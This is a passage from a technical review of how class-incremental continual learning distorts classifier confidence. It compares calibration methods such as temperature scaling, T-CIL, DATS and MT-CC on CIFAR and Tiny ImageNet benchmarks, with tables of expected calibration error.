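The results from Deng and colleagues suggest that miscalibration explains a large part of the forgetting, but not most of it, when only 500 images are stored. Correcting the biased scores with an offset raised plain replay's accuracy by about 14 points, to 36.0%. That gain is larger than the gains of ER-ACE and DER over plain replay, and nearly as large as that of DER++. In the Weight Aligning experiments, joint training on CIFAR-100 reached 70.1%. The networks and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that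 the offset closes less than a third of the gap between plain replay and joint training.

An offset only measures how much can still be repaired in a finished network, not how the errors arose. If biased scores during training led the network to learn worse features, the resulting errors would remain after the offset, even though the bias caused them. A remaining error might also come from the output layer. The network can confuse a cow with a cat because the weight vectors for those two classes are slightly wrong, even if scores are balanced across tasks.

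The fitted offset is only right if the share of each task in the test set is known. When Deng and colleagues raised the last task's share from 10% to 30% without changing the offset, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points, and at 50% it fell by 6.1 to 7.6 points. They treat the offset as a diagnostic rather than a method because a deployed network may see very different proportions from one week to the next.

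Nearly all the evidence comes from modest networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In a test of distillation on news articles in four topics, the offset again repaired most of the damage from imitating the teacher's totals, reducing it from 9.4 points to 0.1 in the main version. But imitating the distributions within each half helped little or not at all, depending on how the topics were grouped.

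The networks also had an output unit for every class from the start. If the output layer instead grows with each task, there are no scores for future classes to store, so removing the matching for later classes might matter less.

Deng and colleagues did not train networks on new domains, so their results don't show how much of the gap between class-incremental and domain-incremental learning is due to bias. In domain-incremental learning, all tasks share the same outputs, so the latest task has no separate group of scores to correct. One could instead add an offset to each label's score, but that would only help if the network was biased towards some labels. Measuring the effect of bias on the gap would require training on the same images in both settings, correcting the class-incremental scores, and then testing both networks on the same classification problem.

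## Making stated confidence match accuracy

Correcting scores leaves many errors, but a network can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong. For example, a hospital could have a doctor check every skin image that the network classifies with less than 90% confidence. This is safe only if the network's more confident answers are right as often as their confidence implies, and after class-incremental training they are usually right less often than that.

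### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a network makes six predictions at 90% confidence and four at 60%, and gets three of each right. In the first bin, accuracy is 50% and the gap is 40 points. In the second, accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 points. The ECE is $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 15 = 30$ points.

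The total doesn't show whether the network is too confident or not confident enough, so *V-ECE* (2026) splits a two-class classifier's error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the example, these would be 24 and 6 points.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) and *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) both describe. If a network is 75% confident on every image but gets 60% of old images and 90% of new ones right, its accuracy on an equal mixture is 75% and its ECE is zero. Its ECE is 15 points on each group measured separately.

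### What one temperature can do

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by a number $T$, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out images. Guo and colleagues found it the simplest and often the most effective of the methods they tested on ordinary networks. It can't undo task-recency bias, because it changes the network's confidence but not the class it predicts.

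To see how the choice of held-out images matters, suppose a network always chooses between two classes and its higher score is always 3 points above the other. Its confidence is then 95%. If a share $a$ of its answers is right, the loss is lowest when its confidence is also $a$, which requires

$$T = \frac{3}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

| Images used to fit $T$ | Accuracy | Best $T$ | Confidence afterwards |
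| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out images of the new task | 90% | 1.4 | 90% |
| Held-out images of old tasks | 60% | 7.4 | 60% |
| Equal numbers of both | 75% | 2.7 | 75% |
| Stored images the network has memorised | 100% | towards 0 | towards 100% |

Images of the new task are easy to hold out, but a temperature fitted on them leaves the network 30 points overconfident on old images. Fitting on both new and old images produces the earlier case, where the overall ECE is perfect but confidence is off by 15 points on each group. Fitting on images the network has memorised makes an overconfident network even more confident.

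In *T-CIL*, Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) found that networks trained with replay on CIFAR-100 classified almost 100% of their stored images correctly. One could keep some of these images out of training, but reserving a quarter of them lowered average accuracy from 56.3% to 53.6%.

### Calibration with new classes and new domains

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of the problem. Three of its four data streams were class-incremental: Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images divided into five tasks of two land types each. The fourth was domain-incremental and used frames from five Atari games, one game per task. The network had to predict which action a trained game-playing agent had chosen. The table gives the ECE after the last task in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

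| Training | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 4.5 (93.0%) | 14.6 (64.4%) | 4.5 (91.5%) | 2.2 (55.1%) |
| Plain sequential | 70.3 (19.9%) | 72.4 (7.9%) | 76.6 (19.8%) | 34.6 (20.6%) |
| Replay | 3.8 (91.0%) | 38.4 (40.4%) | 11.1 (80.6%) | 48.9 (29.3%) |
| DER++ | 2.0 (92.7%) | 36.5 (35.2%) | 11.3 (77.4%) | 12.5 (32.4%) |

With plain training, the calibration error (ECE) on Atari was about half as large as on the other streams. This may have little to do with the setting, because the agent's actions are hard to predict even with all the data, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so the plain network's average confidence on Atari was at most 55%, about the same as the jointly trained network's.

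With replay, Atari had the largest ECE of all. Replay raised its accuracy by 9 points but also raised its ECE by 14, so domain-incremental learning can also produce severe overconfidence. However, some actions never occur in some games, so this stream also has labels that disappear for a while. The streams also use different networks and prediction tasks. A fair comparison would use the same images in both settings, but the later calibration methods for image classifiers described here have only been tried with new classes.

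Evidence from language models also suggests that miscalibration can arise without new classes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a model that learned to use software tools and then to answer science questions. The training method preserved its abilities, but after the second stage the confidence it expressed in words had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 51 points. When the model was instead trained to state a confidence based on how often its own sampled answers were right, the ECE was 13 points, with about the same accuracy.

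Li and colleagues propose replayed calibration, which keeps held-out images from every task in a second store. After each task, it fits the temperature on these images and held-out images from the new task. It can also fit more flexible corrections, such as vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant.

On Atari with replay, a single temperature fitted this way reduced ECE only from 48.9 to 41.1 points, while vector scaling reduced it to 13.8. Vector scaling slightly lowered accuracy, from 29.3% to 27.8%, so the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence rather than better predictions.

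On CIFAR-100 with replay, a single temperature reduced the ECE from 38.4 to 14.6 points, but this was worth little because accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. A temperature alone can't change the network's answers, so accuracy probably fell because Li and colleagues kept the fitted temperature in place while the network trained on later tasks, which changes the training.

### Stored images made harder on purpose

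T-CIL needs no held-out images of old tasks. It makes small changes to the stored images so that the network misclassifies some of them, as it would unseen images. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $y'$, the change is

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y')\big)$$

Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the wrong class more probable. The method then works as follows:

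1. Fit a temperature on held-out images of the new task.
2. Push the stored images of the new task towards the class whose average features are farthest away. Search for the $\epsilon$ at which these altered images give the same best temperature as the held-out ones.
3. Apply the same $\epsilon$ to the stored images of old tasks, but push each towards the nearest wrong class.
4. Fit a single temperature on all the altered images.

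Pushing an image of a cat towards "dog" causes a mistake more easily than pushing it towards "lorry", so old images produce more errors than new ones for the same $\epsilon$. This difference is meant to imitate the lower accuracy on old classes, and it roughly follows the real trend. Between the fifth and tenth tasks on CIFAR-100, the real accuracy gap between old and new tasks grew from 38 to 60 points, and the gap in error rates on the altered images grew from 18 to 44 points.

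T-CIL has to treat old and new images differently to work well. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, the ECE was 27.7 points without calibration, 16.3 with a temperature fitted only on new-task images, and 5.7 with T-CIL. It rose to 16.4 when Hwang and colleagues pushed all images towards the nearest class, and to 14.5 when they pushed all of them towards the farthest.

These figures average the ECE measured after each task on the test images of all classes learned so far. Because each measurement pools old and new classes, overconfidence on the old ones can cancel underconfidence on the new ones.

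### A temperature for each task

Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, computed the ECE separately on each task's test images to look for this problem. Before calibration, confidence was clearly highest on the newest task. The ideal temperature for each task, fitted on its own held-out images, was lowest for the most recent tasks. A single temperature for all tasks is therefore too low for most old tasks and too high for the newest.

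DATS (distance-aware temperature scaling) keeps a store of held-out images from every task, as replayed calibration does. It averages the features of each class and measures the distance $d_c$ from class $c$ to the most similar class in the newest task. After rescaling, this distance is about 0 for the newest classes and at most 1 for the others. The temperature is

$$T(d_c) = w_c\, d_c + T_{\text{base}}$$

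where the stored images determine $w_c$ and $T_{\text{base}}$. With $T_{\text{base}} = 1.2$ and $w_c = 2$, a class from the newest task gets a temperature of 1.2 and an old class at a distance of 0.8 gets 2.8.

At test time, the method assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. It then selects the most common classes that together cover 60% of the test set, averages their distances, and uses that average to set one temperature for the whole set.

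The table gives the average ECE per task in percentage points. The figures in brackets show how much each method changed the ECE on the newest task.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 30.8 | 35.6 | 38.1 |
| One temperature from new-task images | 27.9 (−1.1) | 35.4 (+0.1) | 39.5 (+0.6) |
| Replayed calibration | 12.2 (+7.7) | 10.0 (+6.4) | 14.5 (+7.2) |
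| T-CIL | 12.3 (+7.3) | 9.6 (+7.1) | 10.5 (+16.8) |
| DATS | 8.8 (−2.3) | 7.6 (−1.3) | 11.8 (−2.7) |

Replayed calibration and T-CIL greatly reduced the average calibration error but made calibration worse on the newest task, presumably by making the network underconfident there. On Tiny ImageNet, T-CIL had the lowest average error but worsened calibration on the newest task far more than any other method.

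The same thing happened on two medical datasets, where the newest classes were also the rarest. With one temperature for all tasks, the newest task's ECE rose by 13 points on blood cells and by 10 to 15 on skin lesions. DATS left it almost unchanged on blood cells and lowered it by 2 points on skin lesions. On blood cells, the average ECE over all tasks was about 10 points for each method.

These tests favor DATS, though. Each test set contains images from only one task, so the method can estimate the task from many images at once. If old and new images arrived mixed, it would give them all the same temperature and lose this advantage. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that their approach may work less well when the data change quickly.

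### Two temperatures for different images

Yun and colleagues, who also found old tasks the most overconfident, followed the first task through the whole sequence and recorded accuracy and confidence on its test images:

| Dataset | Accuracy after first task | Accuracy after last task | Confidence after first task | Confidence after last task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 20.4% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
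| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 30.8% | 92.6% | 75.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.6% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 69.8% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 78 points and confidence by only 5, as one would expect from task-recency bias.

Answers were most overconfident when the margin between the two highest scores was largest. When Yun and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 test images into ten equal groups by margin, the best temperature rose from 1.6 in the lowest group to 3.8 in the highest. For a network trained on all the classes at once, it stayed close to 2 in every group.

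Their method, MT-CC, therefore chooses between two temperatures for each image. A very small network makes the choice using the margin, the total probability of the old classes, the total probability of the new ones, and the full list of class probabilities. It doesn't need a task label. As with a single temperature, the predicted classes stay the same.

To train this small network, MT-CC takes the altered images from T-CIL and splits them in half. It uses one half to learn the grouping and both temperatures together, with an extra penalty for any gap between confidence and accuracy within a group. It then refits the temperatures on the other half. The pooled ECE, averaged over the sequence, was:

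| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 28.5 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| One temperature from new-task images | 24.3 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| MT-CC without altered images | 21.3 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| T-CIL | 15.3 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| MT-CC | 10.2 | 4.5 | 15.8 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, most of the improvement came from the altered images rather than the second temperature. A network that learned all of CIFAR-100 at once had an ECE of 0.9 points with either one temperature or two, so the second temperature addresses a problem specific to sequential training.

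MT-CC also did better than T-CIL on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, reducing the ECE from 10.6 to 8.4 points with 20,000 stored images. A pretrained vision transformer that averaged 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100 forgot little, so there was less to correct. Its ECE was only 6.2 points before calibration and 4.6 with MT-CC.

DATS gives the newest classes the lowest temperature, while MT-CC put most images from those classes in the group with the higher temperature, along with many images from old classes. The methods may differ because a cat (an old class) mistaken for a cow (a new class) can have the same scores as a real cow. If only 60 of 100 images with those scores are cows, the right confidence for each image, based on the scores alone, is 60%. But the network looks underconfident when measured only on the 60 cows, because it classifies all of them correctly.

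Perfect calibration within each task would therefore require knowing the task, which is hard for a class-incremental network to identify. DATS gets this information from test sets that contain one task each. MT-CC lacks this information, and its underconfidence on the newest task doesn't raise a pooled ECE if overconfidence in other predictions in the same bin offsets it.

Another result from Yun and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the true labels, which a real network wouldn't have, to set separate temperatures for images of old and new classes. The pooled ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.0 points, no better than with a single temperature. A separate temperature for each true task gave 5.9 points.

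### Whether correcting the bias corrects confidence

If task-recency bias causes much of the overconfidence, correcting the bias should also improve calibration. The best evidence for this comes from Weight Aligning, the method in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* that multiplies all new-class scores by one number. Hwang and colleagues measured its calibration without any temperature scaling:

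| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain replay | 28.2 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| EEIL | 15.5 | 22.0 | 29.7 |
| Weight Aligning | 19.1 | 8.9 | 11.0 |
| Dynamically expandable representation | 21.8 | 22.4 | 39.0 |

On CIFAR-100, Weight Aligning had an ECE 19 points lower than plain replay. Its accuracy was 8 points higher, which accounts for less than half of the difference. The rest must come mostly from lower confidence. Multiplying new-class scores by 0.75, for example, shrinks the differences among them about as much as a temperature of 1.33 would. Weight Aligning also uses distillation, but so does EEIL, which had a much higher ECE than Weight Aligning on CIFAR-100.

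T-CIL lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Weight Aligning from 8.9 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 10.1 to 19.6 on Tiny ImageNet split into 20 tasks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rescaling the new classes breaks the assumption T-CIL relies on when it alters images.

Other ways of correcting the bias were less effective at calibrating confidence. Dynamically expandable representation was the most accurate method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it was badly overconfident, even though its final stage trains on balanced data. That stage uses stored images, and a network that has memorised them can still be too confident on images it hasn't seen. Adjusting for class frequencies made calibration much worse in the ImageNet tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

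BiC, the correction proposed by Wu and colleagues, was also poorly calibrated in the experiments by Yun and colleagues. After temperature scaling on new-task images, its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 34.2 points, compared with 14.3 for EEIL. Even MT-CC reduced BiC's ECE only to 26.7. BiC rescales new-class scores but not old-class scores, so it may not correct overconfidence among the old classes.

*SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve accuracy and calibration together during training. It builds on mixup, which blends two images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% cow gets a target with the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The researchers warn that ordinary mixup can harm calibration when classes are unequal in size or the features are changing, both common in sequential training. Their version blends fixed class templates instead of labels, and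 they report better accuracy and calibration in class-incremental and task-incremental learning.

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using networks trained without replay. They added a small linear layer after the scores and fitted it on held-out images from all tasks. Unlike a temperature, this layer can change which class the network predicts and so correct bias. On Split MNIST, accuracy rose from 19.9% to 37.8% and the ECE fell from 70.3 to 28.1 points. A temperature fitted on the same kind of data left the ECE at 65.6 points.

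On Split CIFAR-100, the added layer reduced the ECE from 72.4 to 22.0 points, but accuracy rose only from 7.9% to 12.0%. Most of the ECE reduction came from the network becoming less confident while still misclassifying 88% of the images.
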